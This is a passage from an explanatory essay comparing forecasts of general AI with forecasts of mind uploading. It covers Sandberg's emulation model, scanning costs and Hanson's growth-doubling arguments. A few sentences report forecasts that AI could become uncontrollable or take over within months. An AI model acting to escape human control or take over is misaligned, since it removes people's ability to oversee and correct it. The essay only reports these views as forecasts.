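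Drexler and the AI Futures Project both expect the automation of AI development to come early and to speed up everything else. Drexler thinks the process can remain a set of tools under human direction, whereas the AI Futures Project expects it to produce a system that can do nearly all cognitive work and that people may not be able to control.

Gwern Branwen made the main economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report appeared. A system that can act for itself, gather the information it needs and carry out a plan will usually outperform one that waits for instructions, so customers and developers will prefer it. Automating the choice of which services to combine would also produce something close to a general agent. Language models have supported this objection since 2019, because one general model has replaced many specialised programs for translating,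 summarising and classifying text.

Drexler's view still describes some of what has happened. Companies run many copies of a model with different instructions, tools and permissions, and often have one copy check another. This may look to a customer like a collection of services, even though the same model provides them all. But once a single model can do most of the services, the event in LEAP's question is not far off, and it can be given a reasonably clear date after all.

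### When adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, think people pay too much attention to when general AI will arrive, however it is defined. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the slow spread of those products through the economy. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain their workers to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous.

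Employment and output so far look as they would expect. Todd, who believes that almost everyone has underestimated AI, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on either. He estimates that people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, which is a small share but higher than the 4% that most LEAP forecasters had predicted.

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the electrical comparison suggests. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing by a factor of 8 per year when he wrote in 2026. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December.

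Revenue measures how much customers will pay for AI, which is some evidence of real use but not of whether they have reorganised their work. People who use AI heavily report much larger benefits than other users. When Sacher and colleagues asked about tasks well suited to AI, 59% of Anthropic staff said such a task took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Some of that gap may close as others learn what the staff already know. But the staff also do an unusual amount of programming and have reasons to think well of their employer's product.

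AI companies are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, because a laboratory that automates its own research does not have to wait for hospitals, courts or customers to change their habits. It can put a new capability to use within weeks, and METR's assessment suggests that this has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a better model in a laboratory is still only an invention, which the wider economy will adopt at the usual pace. This seems right about hospitals, but it is less reassuring if the danger comes from the laboratory. They and the AI Futures forecasters therefore disagree about what matters as well as about what will happen.

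### How forecasters changed their minds

Because the membership of large surveys changes, individual forecasters who publish repeatedly can be more informative about how opinion is changing. Kokotajlo and colleagues named 2027 in their scenario because they thought it the most likely single year. They later added a note explaining that their median years were somewhat later, a difference many readers had missed. When news reports treated later updates as a retreat, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed their past medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to show that the changes had been gradual.

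Most changes in 2025 were nevertheless towards later dates. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd also moved their forecasts to later dates, while Todd, unusually, moved his earlier. AI agents were proving less reliable in practice than their test scores had suggested. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines, had always expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the other AI Futures forecasters did, and in October it cited Karpathy's doubts in support.

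Forecasters shortened their timelines in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. According to Todd, one reason for the general change is that the faster progress that began in 2024 continued. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would last, so many forecasters, including him, chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Redwood Research was surprised by how useful AI had become at a given level of ability, which implied that AI would start to speed up research sooner.

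The AI Futures forecasters changed their dates only slightly in August, when they judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, up from an earlier estimate of 65%. A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the speed-up from AI, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of what the forecasters had predicted. One reason for the low figure was that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. One of the forecasters replied that company revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. Todd's figures are consistent with this reply. They show Anthropic earning at a yearly rate of about $65 billion in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company at that date.

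After METR published its assessment, the authors concluded that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and three months later he and his co-authors all thought it likely in 2027. Others also revised their forecasts. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected to wait until 2032 for AI that learns on the job as people do, but Mowshowitz reports that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

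Mowshowitz thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier, but that some have moved them too far. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, and he thinks people who ignored them are now correcting that mistake all at once. His warning about the size of the changes is reasonable, because in 2025 the same forecasters moved their dates later after a few disappointing months. When a forecast extends an exponential trend, a small change in the estimated growth rate can move the date by a year or more, and the estimates will change again.

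### Who gains from an early or a late date

Company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than their interest in early dates would suggest. Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Todd has argued for early dates himself, but he also published his own misses, and in both of the clear ones he had underestimated the pace of progress.

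People who warn about AI also have an interest in urgency. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to call for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, and that call would be much less pressing if the forecast date were in the 2040s. Critics have the opposite interest, since someone well known for saying AI is overhyped loses standing when it succeeds. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming advances in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

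However, one cannot infer a forecast from the forecaster's interests. Erdil runs a company that hopes to automate work, yet he expects general AI to take decades. Kwa works at METR, whose report did the most to move forecasts earlier, and he notes that some colleagues disagree with his conclusions about how much AI speeds up research.

A precise, near-term forecast protects readers better from bias because they can soon check it. Redwood Research therefore gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027. But it thinks the prediction is unlikely to come true, and wishes Anthropic had made it more precise and named some intermediate steps.

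## Forecasting when mind uploading could arrive

The forecasts compared so far concern machines that people design or train. Mind uploading is a different route to human-level machine labour. Technicians would scan a human brain, build a working model of it, called an emulation, and run it on a computer. Far fewer people have tried to forecast when this could happen than when general AI could arrive. But mind uploading divides more naturally into parts, so a forecaster can estimate when each part will be ready and which is likely to come last.

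### What an emulation needs

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer would either remember the event or have no memory of it.

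To build an emulation, scientists need a scan that shows which neurons connect to which, and preferably which chemicals each connection uses. Scanning methods this detailed work only on dead tissue. Scientists also need to know how each kind of neuron responds to incoming signals and how its connections change as the brain learns. A wiring diagram leaves much of this out, so they have to record living brains as well. Then they need a computer powerful enough to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings to provide sensory input.

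Uploading a mind doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A programmer can write software that imitates an old games console without knowing how any of the games work, as long as the software handles each instruction as the console did. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a brain emulator would similarly need only a list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Its builders might still not know how those parts produce thought.

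The argument assumes that a computer can calculate what a brain does, and that scientists know which details to copy. Nobody yet knows whether neurons and their connections are enough, or whether a faithful copy must also include hormones, supporting cells or individual proteins.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg turned these requirements into a forecast in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown and calculates the result, and Sandberg ran 100,000 of these scenarios.

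| Unknown | What each run draws |
|---|---|
| Level of detail required | A random level, centred on the detailed electrical activity of neurons |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Future price of computing | An S-shaped curve, fitted to a random resample of past data, which eventually levels off |
| Start of large-scale work on scanning | A date within 30 years |
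| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to learn how to turn a scan into a running model | A much wider range, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The level of detail determines *C*, the computing power needed to run one brain at normal speed. If a dollar buys *M*(*t*) of computing power in year *t* and the budget is *B*, the hardware is ready in the first year when

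*M*(*t*) × *B* ≥ *C*.

The emulation arrives when the last piece does:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)).

Suppose a run draws a requirement of 10¹⁶ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and a budget of $100 million. The hardware is ready once a dollar buys 10⁸ MIPS, say in 2058. If large-scale work starts in 2030, scanning that takes 12 years is ready in 2042, and neuroscience that takes 35 years is ready in 2065. The run's result is the latest of the three dates, 2065. A budget of $1 billion would make the hardware ready sooner but wouldn't change the result.

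Among the runs that succeed, the median date for emulation is 2064. A quarter of them succeed by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080, and only 2.4% succeed before 2040. In the 20% of runs that fail, computing power levels off before it reaches the requirement.

The headline median is conditional, as in LEAP's forecast. The success rate matches the 80% chance that LEAP's median expert gives AGI before 2100, so the same conversion applies and moves the median to around 2072. This still leaves out the possibilities that brains are impossible to compute or that scans miss something essential, because Sandberg sees no way to estimate their probability.

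Hardware arrives last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will have working emulations of small animals for years while they wait for computers powerful enough to emulate a human. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when few outsiders are still paying attention.

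### The price of computing

Earlier versions of the paper used an older series of computing prices, which the economist William Nordhaus compiled in 2001. Sandberg reports results from both series and from a third version in which computing power grows exponentially without levelling off.

| Computing prices | Runs that never succeed | 25% point | Median | 75% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer series, levelling off | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
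| Nordhaus series, levelling off | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Exponential, no levelling off | None | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

Counting failed runs, the Nordhaus series gives about a 37% chance of an emulation by 2074, compared with a little over 50% for the newer series. Its median date is still earlier, probably because the runs that needed a lot of computing power failed and the median excludes them.

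Robin Hanson objected to the Nordhaus version because its computing costs approach a permanent floor by about 2040. He could believe that costs would fall more slowly, but the model implied a large chance that growing minds from proteins in wombs would remain cheaper for eons than running them on manufactured devices, which he found wildly implausible. He also objected that the money available in the model never grows, as though economic growth had stopped too.

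The exponential version has no floor, so every run eventually succeeds, but the median date is 51 years later. A single exponential follows the slow long-run trend in computing prices and misses the faster progress after 2000. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the share of runs that fail, but it does not by itself support an earlier date.

The levelling-off curves also allow implausibly high values. For 2100, their 90% range runs from about 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar. At the top of that range, one dollar would buy more computation than a hundred kilograms of matter could perform at the physical limit Sandberg cites. These values have little effect on the median, since hardware does not delay those runs, but they show how little the past data constrain the curve. The dates for scanning and neuroscience are based on even less evidence, and Sandberg describes them as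 his own guesses.

### From worm to human

Most developments since 2014 concern small animals. The table draws on the 2025 report and *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), by Maximilian Schons, the report's project lead.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete for about ten worms | About 50% | Crawls towards simulated chemicals, often inaccurately |
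| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; checking under way in 2025 | 70–80%, about once a second | Turns and swims in response to what it sees |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | About 1% | Reproduces feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | About 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
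| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Close to 0% | Every neuron in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps 166,691 neurons in the male fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes this as the largest brain map to date. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

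Nobody has uploaded a fly, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), despite some excited headlines about fly models. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain controlling a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). After the male map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could examine lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The virtual fly in his title had trained on a single track of a rhythm game and made little use of what it saw.

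The best reason for caution is that scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986 and still have no convincing digital version of it. Schons points out that they lack other data, since even the best recordings capture only half of its neurons. That is a fair defence of emulation in principle, but it also means that scientists with a complete map may still be far from a working model. Schons thinks a faithful emulation of an insect or a young fish could take another three to eight years and about $100 million.

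### Scanning a mouse and a human

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Software would then trace each neuron through the images, and people would correct its mistakes. This proofreading can take 40 hours or more per neuron, and the Trust estimated that it would cost $7–21 billion for a whole brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons recalls that these figures made brain emulation seem absurd to him.

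Schons has since estimated, from the results of a Google AI tracing program, that proofreaders could check 84 times as much tissue per hour as the Trust had assumed. If proofreading becomes almost automatic, he expects the first mouse map to cost $200–300 million and later ones $50–75 million.

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. At the Trust's rate, imaging one would take 240,000 microscope-years, or 24,000 microscopes running for a decade. A newer method called expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until the connections are visible under light microscopes, which are cheaper, and it can also label particular proteins. But a human brain enlarged 24 times in each direction would have a volume of about 18 cubic metres and a weight of about 19 tonnes. The images from one brain would take up perhaps a few per cent of the world's digital storage.

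Schons extrapolates from the mouse to estimate that the first human brain map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. But he expects the entire first human emulation to cost only tens of billions, so his forecast relies on scanning becoming much cheaper by then.

### Which piece now looks last

Computing hardware looks less likely to be the last requirement for uploading to be met than it did in Sandberg's model. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, the kind of chip that also runs AI. The team estimated the wiring between neurons from an MRI scan of its leader, Jianfeng Feng. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, mainly because the chips had to wait for data from one another.

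*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on uploading and AI safety, estimates that an emulation running at normal speed or somewhat faster would need the equivalent of 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000–80,000 an hour. Running it for a year would cost roughly $175–700 million, which is within Sandberg's budget. If the level of detail this estimate assumes is enough, somebody could pay for the hardware now, but nobody has the data. If an emulation has to track individual molecules, it would need at least 17 orders of magnitude more computation, and hardware would again be the obstacle.

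Scanning is difficult mostly because of its scale and cost, since the basic method already works on flies. Progress in working out how a human brain's parts behave is harder to predict. The best optical recordings in mice measure a million neurons about 20 times a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would produce 700 times as much data for a mouse and 860,000 times as much for a human. On current trends, Schons expects whole-brain recordings to be decades away in mice and centuries away in humans, if they are possible in humans at all.

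Researchers would therefore have to infer activity from structure. They could record small pieces of living brain, then scan the same pieces and train an AI model to predict the recordings from the scans. One study of mouse tissue found that the size of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, predicts its strength. Nobody has shown that this approach works for a whole brain. Learning is harder still, because scientists would need to watch synapses change over days, and the methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue.

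Neuroscience now looks like the last requirement for mind uploading to be met, which makes the date harder to predict. In Sandberg's model, runs without a hardware delay tend to reach uploading sooner. But Sandberg also let large-scale scanning begin at any time from 2014, and it has not begun for human brains. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The lack of a hardware delay suggests an earlier date and the wait for scanning suggests a later one, and only a new run of the model could show which has the larger effect.

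### Which arrives first

Forecasts of mind uploading have been badly wrong before. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain on a computer within ten years. The project later published partial models, including one of 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the number in a rat's brain.

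Later forecasts have been more cautious. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) judged uploading by 2063 to be the most likely of four scenarios. Schons gives two projections without attaching probabilities to them. His optimistic projection, which assumes generous funding and no major setbacks, is an emulated mouse in the mid-2030s and an emulated human in the late 2040s. His conservative projection for an emulated human is between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

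Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of anyone in particular. Sandberg and Bostrom would call this a "mind emulation", as opposed to a "person emulation". It might work as well as a person, but it would not give anyone the continued life in a computer that some people hope for from uploading.

His optimistic date is close to the ESPAI researchers' median of 2047 for HLMI, but it is a best case rather than a median. Sandberg's model and the LEAP experts' forecast are easier to compare because both give probabilities. Once converted to account for the chance that AGI does not arrive this century, LEAP's dates happen to divide the future into five equally likely periods. The last column gives the average chance that uploading comes before an AGI that arrives in each period, based on Sandberg's results with the failed runs included.

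| When LEAP's AGI arrives | LEAP experts' probability | Chance that uploading comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2039 | 20% | Under 1% |
| 2039–2050 | 20% | About 8% |
| 2050–2065 | 20% | About 28% |
| 2065–2100 | 20% | About 59% |
| After 2100 or never | 20% | About 75% |

Averaging the last column gives uploading about a one-in-three chance of arriving before general AI. Most of that chance comes from the bottom two rows, where general AI is at least four decades away. Someone who agrees with Metaculus or the AI Futures Project about general AI should put the chance close to zero.

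The one-in-three figure is probably too high even for someone who accepts both forecasts, because it is calculated as if the two dates were independent. Faster computers and better software would help both efforts, and a war or a long recession would delay both. Partial success in neuroscience could also give AI developers useful ideas well before anyone finished an emulation.

Hanson is the best-known advocate of the view that uploading could arrive before general AI. His argument depends on his estimate that general AI will take two to four centuries, which is now hard to defend. Leading AI researchers don't seem to have shared his view, since none of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey picked brain emulation.

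The opposite view now has more support. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that uploading is decades away without general AI, with essentially no overlap between the likely dates of the two. Schons began studying emulation because he hoped it would make advanced AI safer, but the speed of AI progress has made him less sure that it will.

### Whether AI could speed up uploading

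AI has already removed much of the proofreading cost, which was the largest item in the 2023 estimate for the mouse. Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole project nearly as much. Dozens of steps depend on earlier ones, and many involve handling tissue, where chemical processes limit the speed. Technicians need years of hands-on training, the equipment is expensive, and research on human brains raises ethical problems that faster software does not solve.

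These objections are strongest against AI that only helps human scientists. A general AI could also design experiments, run laboratories and direct the building of thousands of microscopes. Even then, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that uploading would take several years after general AI, rather than several months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can test them. Researchers would also want to upload a mouse before they destroyed a human brain by scanning it, and if the scan missed an important protein, they would have to start again with another brain.

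A delay of several years is still short compared with the gap between current forecasts for general AI. If general AI arrived in 2030 and people chose to use it to develop uploading, uploading might follow before 2040, though Sandberg's model gives it almost no chance of arriving by then. If general AI arrived around 2057, the LEAP experts' approximate median, the same delay would put uploading close to Sandberg's estimate of 2064.

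## How mind uploading would change the economic timetable

An emulation could do the economic work of human-level AI even if nobody knew how to write such an AI from scratch. For example, a firm could rent a running copy of a good accountant and get good accounting without anyone understanding how the copy thinks. ESPAI defines HLMI and FAOL in terms of "unaided machines" and doesn't specify how the machines are made. Copies of the best people in every field could therefore satisfy both definitions, if they were cheap to run and had capable robot bodies.

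A firm can also copy an emulation, which it can't do with a person. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions and its millionth copy thousands or less. An employer could train a few emulations intensively and then copy the best one. After that, the cost of another worker would depend mainly on the price of computer hardware, which has been falling for decades.

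Emulations would compete with people for almost every job because they would be so similar to people. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson explains that machines very unlike people leave some jobs that people do better, but an emulation that beats people at one job can probably beat them at most others. He expects emulations' wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of running an emulation, and he expects people to live on their investments.

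### How many emulations $1 million buys

The economic effect of the first emulation depends on its price. Sandberg took $1 million as roughly the price at which an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. For each run of his model, Sandberg then calculated how many emulations that sum would buy on the day the technology arrived. If a dollar buys *M* of computing power on that day and one emulation needs *C*, the number is

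*N* = 1,000,000 × *M*/*C*.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the project's whole budget *B* buys one emulation, so *N* is 1,000,000/*B*. Sandberg's budgets run from $1 million to $1 billion, which puts *N* between 1 and 0.001. With a budget of $100 million, for example, *N* is 0.01. If the price of computing then halved every two years, the price of an emulation would fall to $1 million in about 13 years. The first emulations would be expensive research projects, so employers, workers and governments would have time to prepare.

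When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime. *N* is most often below 1,000 in these runs, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth. The highest figures come from runs in which the brain is simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg doesn't know how plausible they are.

A short wait for the neuroscience makes little difference. In the run described earlier, the neuroscience is ready seven years after the hardware. By then, falling prices would cut the cost of an emulation from $100 million to about $9 million, which is still too expensive for most jobs.

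A sudden change looks more likely now than it did in 2014, because neuroscience is now the requirement for mind uploading most likely to be met last. Running an emulation for a year would currently cost roughly $175–700 million. If that cost halved every two years, it would reach $100,000 in 22 to 26 years. An emulation that arrived in the 2060s could therefore be cheaper than a skilled employee from the start, provided that the cost estimate assumes enough biological detail.

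The cost of electricity might keep the price of emulations high for longer. In most runs of Sandberg's model, an emulation uses more power than a biological brain, and in some it would use more than the world's current electricity output. The model doesn't include the cost of that power.

### Counting in doublings

Some critics objected to studying emulations because they thought that even if emulations came first, AI written from scratch would follow within hours. Hanson replied that emulations could make the economy grow faster, and that the remaining distance to human-level AI is better measured in doublings of the economy than in years.

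He starts from his specialists' estimates that general AI is two to four centuries away. If the economy doubles every 15 years, it doubles 20 times in three centuries. If emulations arrive halfway, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month completes them in ten months.

The general formula needs four quantities. Let *A* be the number of years until general AI without uploading, *U* the number of years until uploading, *D* the present doubling time and *d* the doubling time afterwards. If *U* is smaller than *A*, general AI arrives after

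*U* + *d* × (*A* − *U*)/*D* years.

With Hanson's figures, this is 150 years plus ten months, so uploading brings general AI forward by about 149 years. If uploading comes after general AI, the formula doesn't apply and uploading saves no time.

The calculation assumes that each doubling of the economy brings as much AI progress as it does now. If it brings *k* times as much, the second part of the formula is divided by *k*. Hanson accepts that researchers could learn something by inspecting emulated brains, but he compares this to reading another programmer's tangled code and doubts that it would double the pace. Even if it did, *k* would be two and five doublings would remain. But if half of the economy's growth came from making more emulations rather than from better methods, *k* would be one half and general AI would take 20 doublings.

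Hanson expects the emulations typically to run at 1,000 times human speed, so ten months would feel to them like more than 800 years.

### The case for monthly doubling

Hanson expects such fast growth partly because employers could make emulated workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones. He thinks this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of a computerised workforce would also fall as fast as computing prices, and wider use of computers would make them improve faster. These reasons explain why growth might accelerate, but not why the doubling time should be a month.

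He gets that figure partly from economic history. IEEE Spectrum gives these estimates:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | Not applicable |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

Hanson writes that if the next jump were of similar size, the economy would double in a week to a month. His own factors instead give about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). The shorter figures probably come from an earlier model. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits that model to estimates of world output over two million years. In that model, the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, and another jump brings the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3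 weeks.

Hanson's other argument concerns machines that make machines. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes for Econlib, he describes 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times longer. Hanson then chose one month as the doubling time for the rest of the book.

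### Whether the past eras support a trend

Three eras provide only two jumps, and the data for both are rough. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated prehistoric world output from population figures, and Hanson replaced some of the oldest figures with estimates from genetics.

The predicted doubling time depends heavily on the choice of model. The model that gives about two weeks uses three eras, each blending into the next. Hanson also tried a sum of four growth curves, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that model, the industrial revolution consists of two smaller accelerations, and the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years, depending on which past jump the next one resembles.

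Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew 37-fold. The four-curve version forecast 35-fold growth, while the three-era version, which he prefers and which predicts a faster next era, forecast 22-fold. The three-era version also implies that growth should now be accelerating, but the world economy has recently grown by around 3% a year, slower than the 4.7% that a 15-year doubling time requires.

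The pattern has also been a poor guide to timing. In the preferred version, the next era would have started in 1976 or 1996 if it had begun after as much growth as the hunting or farming era produced. Hanson acknowledges that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

Growth may instead have accelerated continuously as the economy became larger, without separate eras. David Roodman explored this model for Open Philanthropy, building partly on Hanson's work. The model also allows for explosive growth, but it doesn't imply a jump of any particular size. A simple version that Hanson tested fitted much worse than his model of separate eras, with an average error of 10%, and predicted infinite output in 2004. But a model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better, so this difference in fit is weak evidence for distinct eras.

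Even Hanson describes the past jumps in growth as a weak clue. They are a reason not to dismiss much faster growth merely because no one alive has seen it, but they can't show whether output would double every month, every year or every four years. The date of general AI in his calculation depends on that doubling time.

### Physical limits and bottlenecks

Physical production is a better test because the emulation economy would be largely physical. Replying to a reader on Econlib, Hanson wrote that it would mostly produce what emulations need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings.

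In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculates the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvested everything it made. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive would barely change the result, because they are a small part of total output.

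Economies grow more slowly than this today because an extra factory is useless without workers to run it. Binder's calculation concerns AI that controls robots, but it would apply equally to emulations that did the same work.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer series of posts using the same approach, estimates that the doubling time could fall to four to eight months if producers choose faster methods, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It estimates that doubling would still take about half a year even if every plant ran all week without downtime.

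Energy makes monthly doubling especially difficult. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that present-day power sources take around a year to produce the energy that went into building them. For the energy supply to double every month, this payback time would have to fall to about six weeks, even if all the energy went into building more power plants. Hanson could answer that technology would improve during those months, but his calculation requires the improvement at the start.

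The table shows how long the ten remaining doublings would take at different speeds.

| Doubling time after uploading | Basis | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Hanson's choice | 10 months |
| 4–8 months | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with faster methods | 3–7 years |
| 1 year | Binder, with the methods of 2017 | 10 years |
| 2 years | Binder, without fossil fuels | 20 years |
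| 7.5 years | Present growth rate doubled | 75 years |

The last row shows the most that Caplan would expect. He says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, because planning rules and shortages of resources and suitable locations would get in the way. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual speed. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he concludes that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month.

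Hanson replied in an Econlib (2016) exchange that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. The first city or country to remove its obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which would be a strong incentive to remove them. Caplan answered that monthly doubling requires people to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just a few.

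A calculation supports Caplan on this point. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers. Ten doublings would multiply output by 1,024, which would be possible without more workers only if people were essential for no more than about one task in a thousand. Engineers would have four years to automate the last 5% of tasks if output doubled every year, but four months if it doubled every month.

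Binder's figures suggest that the economy could double every year, assuming that governments allow it and investors put nearly everything into growth. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

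Hanson's formula leaves out this delay because it switches to monthly doubling on the day emulations arrive. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him elsewhere as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, followed by doubling "every few months or faster". With a transition that long, general AI could arrive years after uploading, even if Hanson is right about the eventual speed of growth.

### A million fast researchers

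Other critics think ten months is far too long. They imagine a million copies of the best AI researchers, each running a million times faster than a person. If each copy were 100 times as good as an average researcher, and only a thousand average researchers had worked on the problem before, research would speed up by a factor of 100 billion, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

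Hanson replies that a researcher who runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. The whole team would cost as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. Firms could also use fast researchers in most other fields. Innovation would then speed up throughout the economy, so AI would make about as much progress per doubling as before.

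He adds that most useful innovation comes from people who make and use things, not from formal research. Economists who have measured the effect of adding researchers have found that progress rises roughly with the square root of their number. This gives his case only limited support, because the square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and at that speed three centuries of research would still take only about eight hours.

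The argument from cost is stronger, but it depends on how much spare hardware there is. In about a tenth of Sandberg's successful runs, $1 million buys several billion emulations as soon as the technology arrives. At that price, a trillion would cost a few hundred million dollars, which several AI companies could already afford. Speed might be a more serious limit. Present-day chips could run an emulation only somewhat faster than a brain, and researchers who think quickly still have to wait for their experiments.

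Recent history is harder for Hanson to explain. At his rate of growth, the world economy completed about two-thirds of a doubling between 2016 and 2026. In that time AI went from beating the best Go players to producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. AI progressed much faster than the economy grew because money and researchers moved into it from the rest of the economy. Money and researchers could move into AI again after uploading, which would make *k* much larger than Hanson allows. The shift also makes uploading less likely to come first.

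### The sum with current dates

Under current forecasts, the order of the two events matters more than the speed of growth. The table applies Hanson's formula to several pairs of dates, assuming a current doubling time of 15 years.

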